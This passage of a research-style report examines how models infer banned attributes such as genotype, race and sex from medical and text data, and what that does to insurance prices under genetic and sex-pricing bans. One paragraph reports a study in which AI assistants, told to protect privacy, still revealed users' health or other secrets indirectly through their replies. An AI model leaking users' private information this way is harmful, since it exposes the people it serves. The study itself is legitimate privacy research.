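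Prince and Schwarcz also argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the banned attribute contains predictive information that the permitted data cannot capture more directly. They expect the risk to be greatest when the attribute causes the outcome, as when a gene variant causes a disease. The risk is lowest when the attribute predicts the outcome only because it tracks something else the company could measure, and in that case richer data reduce the problem. For example, if sex predicted car accidents only through the number of miles people drive, an insurer that recorded mileage would gain nothing from reconstructing sex.

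However, "inevitable" is too strong for rare variants. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) lists the conditions for omitted-variable bias: the attribute must affect the outcome, be missing from the analysis and correlate with an item that remains. A very rare attribute can meet all three conditions and still have almost no effect on the model. Suppose only one person in 10,000 carried the variant, as with Huntington's disease, and the flag marked 80% of carriers and 20% of others. Only 0.04% of flagged people would be carriers. With the same 15-point effect on claims, the flag's weight would be less than 0.006 points, and an insurer would need records of hundreds of millions of customers to distinguish it from chance. Rare variants are therefore much harder to rebuild than common variants or polygenic indexes, unless an item points to them very strongly, as membership of a patients'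 group might.

### Did the model infer the gene?

A model that adds up 25 small weights can rebuild carrier status without labeling anyone a carrier. If a regulator suspected this and had an engineer search the model for such a label, the engineer would find nothing.

In the simplest case, where the clues have no effect of their own on claims, an outsider could still work out from the prediction how likely a person is to carry the variant. The best possible prediction is then 5% plus 15 percentage points times the probability that the person is a carrier. A predicted claim rate of 12.5% means an even chance of carrying the variant, although the model never calculated that chance separately. If some clues do affect claims, the same 12.5% might belong to a non-carrier who smokes, and nobody could tell from the prediction alone.

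Claims data can't distinguish the risky hobby from the flag either if nobody has recorded genotypes. Both produce the same data, with claim rates of 9.6% among people who have the trait and 5.4% among the rest. Any fitting method would give them the same weight, although the hobby is itself dangerous and the flag predicts claims only because it is correlated with the gene.

Recording the attribute helps with some kinds of test but not all. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the best score combines a directly relevant record, such as financial activity, with a stand-in for the protected group, such as the language people speak at home. In the second, the best score is simply wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines whether people repay. Most people would call the first score profiling and be more comfortable with the second. Yet the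 pattern of outcomes, group membership and scores is identical in the two worlds, so both scores must pass or both must fail any test that uses only those facts. Seeing the models' inputs does not help much unless the auditor also knows what they mean and what causes what.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, found a related problem with a common definition of bias, under which a decision is biased if changing only the person's protected attribute would change it. In the German credit records they studied, all the single people who borrowed to buy a car were men. A rule that approves single people who want a car loan therefore makes the same decision about every applicant in the data as a rule that approves single *men* who want one, yet only the second rule is biased under the definition. Sonna and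 Grastien proved that one can always construct such a pair of rules when other information about a person reveals the protected attribute in this way.

An auditor therefore learns more by asking whether an item's weight would shrink if the model also included the customer's genotype. The auditor can measure this, at least for ordinary regression, but only with genotypes from a sample of customers. A law that forbids insurers to obtain genetic information also stops them from collecting that sample themselves.

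## How well current models recover race, health and genotype

Researchers can measure how much some data reveal about an attribute by training a model to predict the attribute from those data, then testing it on new people. The result is a minimum, because a better model might predict the attribute more accurately. It also applies only to models trained to predict that attribute. An insurance pricing model trained on the same data to predict claims may infer much less about it.

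Most of these studies report an AUC. To illustrate what this means, suppose a model ranks the thousand applicants by how likely they seem to be carriers. With an AUC of 0.64, the top 100 would include about 20 of the 100 carriers, twice as many as a random draw. With an AUC of 0.95, they would include about 69. These estimates assume that the scores of carriers and non-carriers follow bell curves of equal width. The best results for race and sex are around 0.95 or higher, while a recent attempt to recover genotype from heart videos reached 0.64.

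### Race and sex in medical data

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

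Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. Models still did better than chance when the researchers shrank X-rays to four by four pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. A hospital therefore could not hide race by blanking out one part of the picture.

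Later work disagrees about where the information comes from. *RadDiff* (2026) compared chest X-rays that a model had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients. Many of the differences it found involved medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes, and it concludes that such non-biological factors largely explain the predictions. But Gichoya and colleagues' models did about as well when all their training images came from one hospital or one type of machine. The model may also not have used the differences that *RadDiff* found to classify the images.

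Race is harder to predict from heart ultrasound than from some other kinds of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and often failed at new hospitals. To predict race, they seemed to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

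A few routine vital signs can contain some information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen to predict whether patients in American intensive care units were Black or White. It compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a logistic regression, which mostly adds up the separate effect of each measurement. The difference suggests that much of the information lay in combinations of measurements.

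The measurement most informative about race was the reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate blood oxygen. Skin colour affects its readings. A model given oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate predicted race with an AUC of 0.72. When Velichkovska and colleagues replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured inside an artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. A better device might therefore remove some of the racial information, which choosing variables more carefully would not do. Until then, a model can use the device's error to infer race as easily as it can use a real difference between patients.

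Models predict sex from medical data more consistently. *Electrocardiographic sex index* reports an AUC above 0.9 for predicting sex from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, including on data from outside the hospital system that supplied the training data. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes earlier work in which a model predicted sex almost perfectly from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model was much less accurate at predicting who smoked, although smoking damages blood vessels and might seem easier to detect.

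All these models were trained to predict the attribute itself. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) instead trained a model on about 34,000 chest X-rays to diagnose disease. They then froze it and tested how well a small additional layer could predict race from its learned features. The AUC was 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. Both are much lower than what Gichoya and colleagues found, though the comparison is rough because the studies sampled patients differently. Sutariya and Petersen also cite earlier work in which a diagnostic model held about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that training on diagnosis added little information about race.

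This is somewhat reassuring for insurance, because it shows that a model can have access to an attribute and make little use of it. However, Sutariya and Petersen followed several practices that reduce bias. A pricing model would also be more likely to recover an attribute if it greatly improved the prediction of claims.

### Personal traits in text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. The researchers used 520 real Reddit profiles, which they did not publish because the data was sensitive (*SPARC*, 2026). They found that neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training protected people effectively. Many later studies use SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people.

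*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how well the language model Llama-3.3-70B could infer personal traits from real people's ChatGPT histories, with identifying details removed. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country of residence, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. If half the participants were women, guessing gender at random would score about 0.5. The participants' search and video histories revealed about as much as their chats. The participants were mostly young, fluent in English and comfortable with technology, so the model might do worse on other people.

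An insurer that deletes its customers' letters may still have data from which a model could infer personal attributes, because some language models keep a running numerical summary of what they have read. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a second model was given less than 0.2% of the numbers in that summary and none of the text. It estimated the ages of 300 SynthPAI authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. It also did better than always guessing the most common answer for sex, relationship status and education.

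Text can reveal a person's health without mentioning it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants the private records of invented users and asked them to do errands such as booking a hotel. In some replies, the assistants asked for a fridge to store medicine or for food with less salt. A separate language model read only the request and the reply, then guessed the user's secret, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble.

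Under instructions to protect privacy, the assistant GPT-6.1-Sol never named the secret, but the reader's top three guesses included it in 25% of cases. The figure was 16% for two other assistants, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Huang and colleagues counted a case if any of five replies gave the secret away, and subtracted the correct guesses that the reader made when the assistant had no sensitive records. The result shows that a reader may need little text to infer a secret. It does not show how often people's own messages reveal their health, because the assistants had been given the secrets and the users were invented.

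A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about unusual people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading language models misjudged writers' ages when their style ran against the stereotype. Older people tend to write more formally, so a model that relies on style will often be right, but it will overestimate the age of a formal teenager. In insurance, a similar mistake could make a non-carrier who shares many habits with carriers pay a higher premium for a gene variant she does not have.

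Published tests also use older models. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system that builds profiles from people's Reddit histories, used GPT-4o, and the study of ChatGPT histories used a similarly old model. Newer models may infer more or refuse more often. None of these studies tried to infer a genotype from text.

### Future illness in health records

An insurer usually cares more about whether a customer will become ill than about who she is. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of a language model to predict illness. Their model, Delphi-2M, predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It covers more than 1,000 diseases, and its inputs are past diagnoses, the age at each one, sex, body-mass index, smoking and drinking.

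Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank and tested it on another 100,639. The average AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.76, and it fell to 0.70 when the model could use only records from at least ten years before the diagnosis. They calculated both figures by comparing people of the same sex and similar age, so the figures leave out how well age and sex alone predict illness. When they left a one-year gap between the last record and the year to be predicted, the AUC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 for 1.93 million people in Denmark, even though the Danish records had nothing on weight, smoking or drinking.

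Accuracy varied widely between diseases. The AUC was 0.97 when the next event was death, though next-event predictions often reflect an acute illness in the preceding weeks. For asthma, the model's predictions differed little from what age and sex would suggest. For heart disease and dementia, the model did about as well as the risk scores doctors use. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months.

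The average AUC can also make individual predictions seem more accurate than they are. When Delphi-2M simulated people's health from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses it predicted for the first year were correct. The share fell below 14% after 20 years, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from gaps in the records. Its predicted rate of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was eight times as high for people who had any other hospital data, partly because UK Biobank lacked hospital records for some participants. An insurer whose files had different gaps might not get the same accuracy.

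Models seem to predict health better when they have more measurements. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) introduced HealthFormer, which was trained on 667 measurements, including blood tests, sleep, blood sugar and gut bacteria, from more than 15,000 people. It improved predictions of disease onset and death for 27 of 30 outcomes, and beat established clinical risk scores in every comparison.

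A single test can also reveal illness far from the organ it examines. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect 1,243 conditions from ECGs at two American medical centres. The models detected 78 of them with an AUC above 0.8 at one centre and above 0.75 at the other. These included acute leukaemia and liver damage from alcohol as well as heart disease.

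The models may have been detecting general sickness more than particular diseases. For instance, the output for respiratory failure identified patients with sepsis as well as the output for sepsis did, and four such outputs could detect 35 of the 37 most detectable conditions outside the heart. The patients also received their diagnoses within 30 days of the ECG, so most were already ill. An insurer can still charge someone more if she seems generally unwell, without knowing what is wrong with her.

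### Genotype in images of the heart and eye

In *Deep learning model for genotype prediction from echocardiographic videos*, Kiyohara, Fukagawa and colleagues (2026) studied 258 patients in Tokyo with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart. Genetic tests had found a harmful variant in 117 of them. The researchers trained a model to identify these patients from ultrasound videos of the heart, and compared it with the Madrid genotype score, which doctors can calculate from medical charts.

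The Madrid score uses five facts: muscle disease, a family history of dilated cardiomyopathy, a weak electrical signal on the ECG, no high blood pressure, and no sign of one type of electrical delay. High blood pressure can itself damage the heart, so a patient without it is more likely to have a genetic cause. The score had an AUC of 0.73, against 0.64 for the video model. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.76, a small but statistically significant gain over the score alone.

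The video model did no better than guessing at identifying carriers of *LMNA* variants, with an AUC of 0.49. An insurer would particularly want to find these carriers because they have a high rate of dangerous heart rhythms. However, only 22 patients had an *LMNA* variant, so chance could have moved the AUC by about 0.1 in either direction. The model might have a weak ability that the study was too small to detect.

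Results are much better for inherited eye diseases. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging-Based Diagnosis of Retinal Dystrophy* (Chuchmacz, Bobowska and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts to identify the responsible gene from images of the retina. A 2019 study distinguished three genes with an average accuracy of 90%, although it used few patients. A larger system, Eye2Gene, chooses among 63 genes. At the London hospital where its developers first tested it, its five best guesses included the right gene 83.9% of the time, more often than experts' guesses did. Five random guesses would succeed about 8% of the time if all the genes were equally common, though always naming the five most common genes would do better than that. The developers also confirmed that Eye2Gene worked at five other centres, including ones in Oxford and São Paulo.

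Eye2Gene may succeed because damage to the retina is directly visible and its pattern differs by gene. Its developers also had one of the world's largest collections of images of such damage. But even here, the link between gene and appearance is loose. Kang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Testing in Inherited Retinal Disease*, note that people with the same variant can have very different symptoms, and that researchers have linked more than 340 genes to these diseases. Genetic tests find a cause in only about 61% of patients, which limits the number of confirmed cases a model can learn from.

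### Is genotype harder to recover than race or sex?

The results so far suggest that it is, although they come from different populations and the AUCs are only roughly comparable.

| Attribute | Data | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | X-rays | 0.91–0.99 | Gichoya and colleagues |
| Sex | Retinal photographs | 0.97 | Cited in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* |
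| Sex | ECG | 0.92–0.95 | *Electrocardiographic sex index* |
| Race (Black or White) | Four vital signs | 0.74 | Velichkovska and colleagues |
| Smoking | Retinal photographs | 0.71 | Cited in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* |
| Any harmful variant, among heart patients | Heart videos | 0.64 | Kiyohara and colleagues |
| *LMNA* variant, among heart patients | Heart videos | 0.49 | Kiyohara and colleagues |

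Sex affects the whole body, and race affects people's treatment and surroundings as well as how some devices measure them, so both leave many traces in medical data. A variant in a single gene may leave no trace until the disease begins. The patients in the heart and eye studies were already ill, but an insurer would most want to identify carriers who are still healthy. A healthy 30-year-old with an *LMNA* variant may have a heart that looks normal on video, which would give a model nothing to detect.

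Differences in the amount of data may explain part of the gap. Kiyohara and colleagues had 258 patients, while researchers who study race or sex can use hundreds of thousands of images because hospitals routinely record both. If hospitals tested more patients' genes, the AUC for predicting genotype from heart videos might rise above 0.64.

Rare variants would remain hard to identify with confidence, because most people predicted to be carriers would not be. In the Tokyo study, 14 of the 17 patients with a Madrid score of four had a variant, but that share was high partly because 45% of all the patients had one. A score of four was about 5.6 times as common among patients with a variant as among the others. If one healthy applicant in 500 carried such a variant, and the score worked as well on applicants as on patients, only about one in 90 applicants with a score of four would be a carrier.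 The score would probably do worse than that, since its designers built it for people who already have the disease.

Polygenic indexes avoid the problem of rarity because everyone has one. But in Azevedo and colleagues' prostate cancer data, the facts that insurers already use captured little of what the index could predict. *Integration of polygenic and gut metagenomic risk prediction for common diseases* likewise found, over about 18 years of follow-up, that adding indexes to conventional risk factors improved prediction of coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and prostate cancer. The conventional factors therefore did not contain all the useful information in the indexes. A model with far richer records might recover more of it.

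### Predicting the disease without the genotype

Models can predict illness well without recovering anyone's genotype. A high HbA1c result predicts diabetes because it reflects high blood sugar, whether the cause is genes, diet or both. An enlarged heart predicts heart failure in both carriers and non-carriers. If adding the genotype to a model that includes these measurements doesn't improve its predictions, the measurements are not proxies for the genotype under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, even though carriers have worse results on average.

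A genetic ban still protects carriers who have no signs of illness, but carriers with early signs may pay more because of those signs. Better health data could reveal early signs in more carriers, which would shrink the group the ban protects without anyone breaking the rule.

Epigenetic tests are harder to classify because they measure chemical marks on DNA that change with age and experience, not the genetic sequence itself. *How Old Are You, Actuarily?* (Rud and Uberoi, 2025) describes insurers' interest in using these marks to estimate "biological age". The gap between that estimate and a person's real age predicts health outcomes about as well as mental health or habits such as smoking do. The gap is partly heritable, so it may carry some information about genes. It also varies with stress from discrimination, poor housing and access to health care, so an insurer that used it could charge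 disadvantaged groups more. Newer tests estimate biological age from proteins without examining DNA, which raises a separate question about which laws cover them.

Insurers would not normally have most of the data used in these studies. They would have to collect a sample for an epigenetic test. Hospitals hold the X-rays, heart videos and retinal photographs, and technology companies hold the chat histories. Life insurers ask applicants about smoking, weight, blood pressure, past illness and family history, while health insurers also receive claims that list diagnoses. Of the models described here, Delphi-2M is the closest to what an insurer could build from its own files. The Danish test is probably the best guide to how accurate such a model would be, because it relied on little more than age, sex and hospital diagnoses. Insurers could get richer data if customers agreed to share readings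 from smartwatches, some of which can record a simple ECG.

For some genetic diseases, an insurer may learn more from asking about family history than from any of these models. The Madrid score, which uses five facts from patients' charts, outperformed the video model. One of those facts is family history, which life insurers in Britain and Australia are still allowed to ask about.

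## What happens to prices when an insurer can partly infer the banned attribute

Insurers' files contain some information about customers' genes, but not enough to replace a genetic test. This partial information weakens adverse selection but also reduces risk pooling. If insurers could infer the genes perfectly, the ban would have no practical effect.

### Two prices instead of one

Suppose the law bars the insurer from using the gene variant but allows it to use the flag that marks 80 of the 100 carriers and 180 of the 900 non-carriers. The insurer expects 25 claims from the 260 flagged applicants, so it charges them 9,615 each. It expects 40 claims from the other 740, so it charges them 5,405 each. Without the flag, it would charge everyone 6,500.

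If everyone still buys, the common price's transfer from non-carriers to carriers falls from 1.35 million to 1.12 million, so 83% of it survives. In general, the share that survives is

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the insurer's estimate of each person's chance of being a carrier and whether they really are one. For the flag, ρ is 0.41 and ρ² is about 0.17.

A model can therefore seem accurate and still leave most of the pooling in place. The flag has an AUC of 0.80. The 25 independent clues described earlier had an AUC of 0.92, and if an insurer priced on them, about 58% of the transfer would remain. With an AUC of 0.64, the figure for predicting genotype from heart videos, about 98% would remain. Only a tenth of the applicants are carriers, so even a good model cannot identify them with certainty.

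Who pays changes a lot, which these averages don't show. An unflagged non-carrier pays 405 more than his fair price, while a flagged one pays 4,615 more. The 180 flagged non-carriers, a fifth of all non-carriers, now provide 74% of the transfer. Among carriers, the discount falls from 13,500 to 10,385 for those with the flag and rises to 14,595 for the 20 without it.

The table compares this flag with a more accurate one and a perfect one. It assumes that everyone buys.

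| Who has the flag | Price with flag | Price without flag | Implicit tax on flagged non-carriers | Implicit tax on other non-carriers | Transfer to carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 6,500 | – | 32% | 1.35 million |
| 80% of carriers, 20% of others | 9,615 | 5,405 | 102% (180 people) | 9% (720 people) | 1.12 million |
| 95% of carriers, 5% of others | 15,179 | 5,087 | 240% (45 people) | 2% (855 people) | 0.53 million |
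| All carriers, nobody else | 20,000 | 5,000 | – | 0% (900 people) | 0 |

The first flag cuts the implicit tax for most non-carriers from near the top of Hendren's range for working markets to near the bottom. For the 180 non-carriers who are flagged, it raises the tax above all his estimates for failed markets. The more accurate flag harms fewer non-carriers but harms each of them more. Partial inference thus concentrates adverse selection in a smaller group without removing it.

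### When flagged non-carriers leave

Whether the flag helps depends on how much non-carriers will pay. If they know their status and will pay at most 6,200, all 900 leave under a ban without the flag. With the flag, the 720 unflagged non-carriers stay, because their price is 5,405. The 180 flagged ones leave, and the value lost because non-carriers go without cover falls from 1.08 million to 216,000.

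If non-carriers will pay at most 6,600, the flag does harm. All 1,000 people would buy at 6,500 without it. When the insurer uses it, the 180 flagged non-carriers leave, and the 80 flagged carriers must pay 20,000, as they would without a ban. The ban now helps only the other 20 carriers, whose records did not get them flagged and who pay 5,405.

If non-carriers are willing to pay 10,000, nobody leaves in either case, and the flag only changes how much each group pays. A regulator therefore can't judge an insurer's use of inference from its model's accuracy alone. The regulator also has to know whether the common price would have driven people away.

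Competition can force insurers to use a proxy like the flag even if none of them wants to charge carriers more. If one company charges everyone 6,500 and a rival offers 5,405 to people without the flag, the first company keeps only the 260 flagged customers. Each of them costs 9,615 in claims on average, so the company loses 810,000.

A flagged non-carrier could prove the insurer wrong with his negative test result, but the ban stops the insurer from using it. An exception for negative results would help him and hurt the flagged carriers. Once all 180 flagged non-carriers have shown their results, the insurer knows that the other 80 flagged people are carriers and charges them 20,000. If the exception also covered unflagged applicants, the unflagged carriers would lose their discount in the same way.

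Compulsory purchase would stop the flagged non-carriers from leaving but would not lower their price of 9,615. Conley (2019), a sociologist at Princeton, proposes combining compulsory long-term care insurance with a ban on price discrimination and subsidies for people who cannot afford the insurance. He argues against relying on a ban on insurers' access to genetic information, because people can still calculate their own risk and buy accordingly. His ban on price discrimination would also stop insurers from using the flag, because they would have to charge everyone the same price.

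### Could insurers catch up with buyers?

Azevedo and colleagues' study of critical illness insurance shows how much selection insurers already prevent by using what they know. If insurers had to charge every man the same price for the six-disease policy, the implicit tax would be 69%, even if buyers knew only non-genetic facts such as their weight, smoking and family history. That is within Hendren's range for failed markets. When insurers sort customers by those facts, the tax in the standard class falls to 9%. Sorting also reduces pooling, since men with a worse medical history pay more or may not get cover at all.

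Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating adverse selection if insurers also get better at predicting disease from non-genetic data that correlate with the polygenic index.

An insurer reduces the advantage buyers get from knowing their genetic status only if it learns something correlated with that status. Suppose it learns which of the thousand applicants smoke, and smoking is equally common among carriers and non-carriers. It can now predict claims better and charge smokers more, but a tenth of the smokers and a tenth of the non-smokers are still carriers, so each group has its own selection problem.

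In Azevedo and colleagues' results, insurers can predict coronary artery disease much better than breast cancer, but this does not protect them from buyers who know their own index. Non-genetic facts account for 36.8% of the variation in liability to coronary artery disease and only 6.0% for breast cancer. Yet with a future index at the lower limit of accuracy, the implicit tax is 65% for coronary artery disease and 58% for breast cancer. The index would explain a further 10.8 percentage points of the variation for coronary artery disease and 12.9 points for breast cancer.

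Azevedo and colleagues expect slow progress in non-genetic prediction, for three reasons. First, three generations of formulas for heart disease risk, published in 1998, 2013 and 2023, performed about equally well in recent comparisons. Second, prediction models for prostate cancer rely on biological markers that become informative only once the disease has begun. Third, measurements of molecules in the body mostly reflect a person's current condition, and epigenetic marks reflect past exposures, whereas a polygenic index is fixed at conception.

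Models from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on the first reason. Delphi-2M only roughly matched existing risk scores for heart disease, but HealthFormer, which uses hundreds of measurements, beat the clinical scores it was compared with. So twenty-five years of similar results from formulas with a handful of inputs are a poor guide to how well models with much richer data can predict, though insurers rarely have such data.

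The other two reasons are better supported, since Delphi-2M's advantage over predictions from age and sex almost disappeared when it predicted 20 years ahead. A model can get much better at detecting early disease without inferring anything about a healthy 35-year-old's genetic risk.

This matters less to an insurer that can change its prices every year, since it can wait for signs of illness and then charge more. A critical illness insurer that sells a 30-year policy at a guaranteed price has to estimate the risk at the start. The new models do not yet give much reason to expect insurers to predict risk over such long periods as well as buyers who know their polygenic index. Researchers could test this directly by adding polygenic indexes to a model like HealthFormer and measuring how much they improve its predictions decades ahead.

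### After Europe banned pricing by sex

The European Union's ban on pricing insurance by sex shows what happens when insurers can no longer use an easily observed fact. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. According to Pinsent Masons' *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others*, a Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged a national law that used this exception for life insurance.

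The Court of Justice ruled in their favour on 1 March 2011. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2011), the court objected that the exception had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. The decision did not depend on whether the statistics were accurate. The court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt. The European Commission (2012) expected prices to rise for groups that had paid less, such as young women buying car insurance.

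Prices in Britain moved in that direction. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison site, compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the ban. In the first month, average car premiums rose by 8% for women and fell by 6% for men, narrowing the gap from 14% to 2%. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose by 50%. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reported another early study, which found a rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19.

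The difference between 50% and 22% shows how rough these early figures are. Other things were also changing. In Actuarial Post's *‘Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, the director of AA Insurance said car premiums were already falling and insurers were allowing for coming legal changes to reduce the cost of whiplash claims. A 2016 legal commentary from Newcastle University described the evidence of the ruling's effect in Britain as limited. It also noted that the court had not told insurers to raise women's prices, and that they could have lowered men's instead.

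The AA director added that the ban had led insurers to reassess how they used age, occupation, postcode and car model. All of these can predict accidents in their own right, but some also reveal a driver's sex. A clearer example comes from Conley, who describes how American car insurers' websites asked his 19-year-old son for his subject of study, his grades and whether he belonged to a fraternity. Fraternity members may well have more accidents, but nearly all of them are men, so under a ban on pricing by sex the question would also largely reveal the applicant's sex.

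Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated how much such proxies might substitute for gender in pricing. They used about 37,000 contracts that a German car insurer held in 2011, before the ban. Women aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year less than otherwise similar men, when the average premium was around €465. The difference was small between ages 26 and 65, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than similar men.

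They then removed sex from the pricing formula and let the weights on everything else adjust. They also calculated prices that removed the effect of sex without letting the other factors absorb it. The two sets of prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers, but they differed for the young and the old, and most of all for young women. Only removing sex from the formula would let young women keep part of their discount. Engine power was probably one of the main proxies, because women aged 21 to 25 drove cars with an average of 59 kilowatts, while men the same age drove cars with an average of 78.

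Aseervatham and colleagues also found that removing sex barely reduced how well the formula matched the insurer's actual prices, and they take this as a sign that other items can easily replace it. But sex hardly affected most drivers' prices, so removing it would have made little difference to the overall fit even without proxies. The results for young women are better evidence of whether other items can replace sex.

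One study ran a simulation with invented data, varying the correlation between the banned attribute (sex) and a permitted item. At a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of the original price gap between the sexes remained, close to the 36% that squaring the correlation would suggest. The study also found that an insurer could make permitted items stronger proxies for sex by letting the effect of items such as engine power vary with age, a common and innocent-looking way to improve a pricing formula.

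These are estimates of what insurers could have charged, based on one company's old prices, not what they charged after the ban. They also provide little evidence about adverse selection, because the study covered liability insurance. Every German car owner must have it, so safe drivers could not leave the pool without giving up their cars.

Even if no customers leave, a common price may be higher than the average of the old prices. Aseervatham and colleagues cite evidence that car premiums rose after Montana and Michigan adopted unisex rates. Insurers may add a margin when they don't know how their mix of customers will change, an explanation they mention for similar findings in Belgium and the Netherlands.

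### Annuities that sort their own buyers

Insurers can undo some of the redistribution a ban causes without inferring anything about individual customers. An annuity turns a lump sum into an income for life. Women live longer on average, so insurers that price by sex give a woman less income each year than a man who pays the same amount. A ban on pricing by sex therefore moves money from men to women.

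Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, modelled the effect of such a ban on Britain's compulsory annuity market. They found that changes in the contracts insurers offer could undo up to half of the redistribution expected if everyone had to take a standard annuity, as in American Social Security.

An insurer can separate people by offering a choice of contracts. For example, one annuity might pay 10,000 a year for life, and another 12,000 a year for ten years and 6,000 a year after that. Someone who lives for ten more years receives 100,000 from the first or 120,000 from the second, while someone who lives for 30 more years receives 300,000 or 240,000. People who expect to die early therefore tend to prefer the second, and more of them will be men. The insurer offers both contracts to everyone on the same terms, as the law requires,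 but each attracts a different mix of buyers.

This resembles Rothschild and Stiglitz's sorting of buyers by how much cover they take, but it sorts them by when the money arrives. It works even though people have to buy an annuity. A rule against proxies would not prevent it, because the insurer learns about customers from what they choose to buy. However, the estimate comes from a model, and "up to half" means at least half of the redistribution survives. To protect the rest, a regulator would have to limit the range of contracts, which would also remove choices that some people value for other reasons.

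### Separating inference from flexibility

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons why prices rise for a protected group when a company replaces a simple formula with a machine-learning model. The model may infer the banned attribute, in this case race, from other data, which the paper calls triangulation. Or the model may be more flexible than the formula and so describe the effect of the permitted data more accurately.

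A more flexible model can change prices even if it learns nothing about race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debts, and they default at rates of 2%, 4% and 12%. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 1%, 6% and 11%. A flexible model predicts all three correctly, so its estimates are higher for borrowers with low and high debts and lower for those with medium debts. If a racial group has a larger than average share of its borrowers at the two extremes, it will pay more on average after the lender switches to the flexible model, even though debt affects everyone's risk in the same way.

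A lender with records of race can compare the two explanations by adding race to the simple formula. If the formula's prices then roughly match those of the machine-learning model without race, triangulation is a plausible explanation. If the two models' prices still differ substantially when both include race, flexibility accounts for that difference. The answer can depend on whether the lender adds race or switches models first, because a flexible model may use race differently from a simple one.

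Fuster and colleagues applied this distinction to American mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the credit market, the switch widened differences in interest rates between and within racial groups, mainly because of flexibility.

A larger gap in prices is therefore weak evidence that the lender's model has broken a ban on using race, and stopping the model from inferring race might leave most of the new gap in place. But the result depends on the data. A lender that also had borrowers' shopping records or location histories would have many more clues to race, and triangulation could account for a larger share of the gap.

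## Removing the banned attribute from a model

An insurer can use several methods to try to stop its model from inferring a banned attribute. Methods that change what the model computes are stronger than those that change its input data.

### Deleting the attribute and its proxies

After the column for a banned attribute is deleted, a model may still be able to infer the attribute from the remaining data. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by predicting the deleted attribute in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. The AUC ranged from 0.68 for race in a survey of American employment to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. It was 0.93 for sex in census data on income, where another column labels some people "husband" or "wife" and so reveals their sex.

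An insurer can also delete the strongest proxies. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the column most correlated with the attribute, until a model trained on the remaining columns could predict the attribute no better than chance. They also biased the training records by changing some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. As the remaining proxies grew weaker, this bias had less effect on predictions of the group's outcomes.

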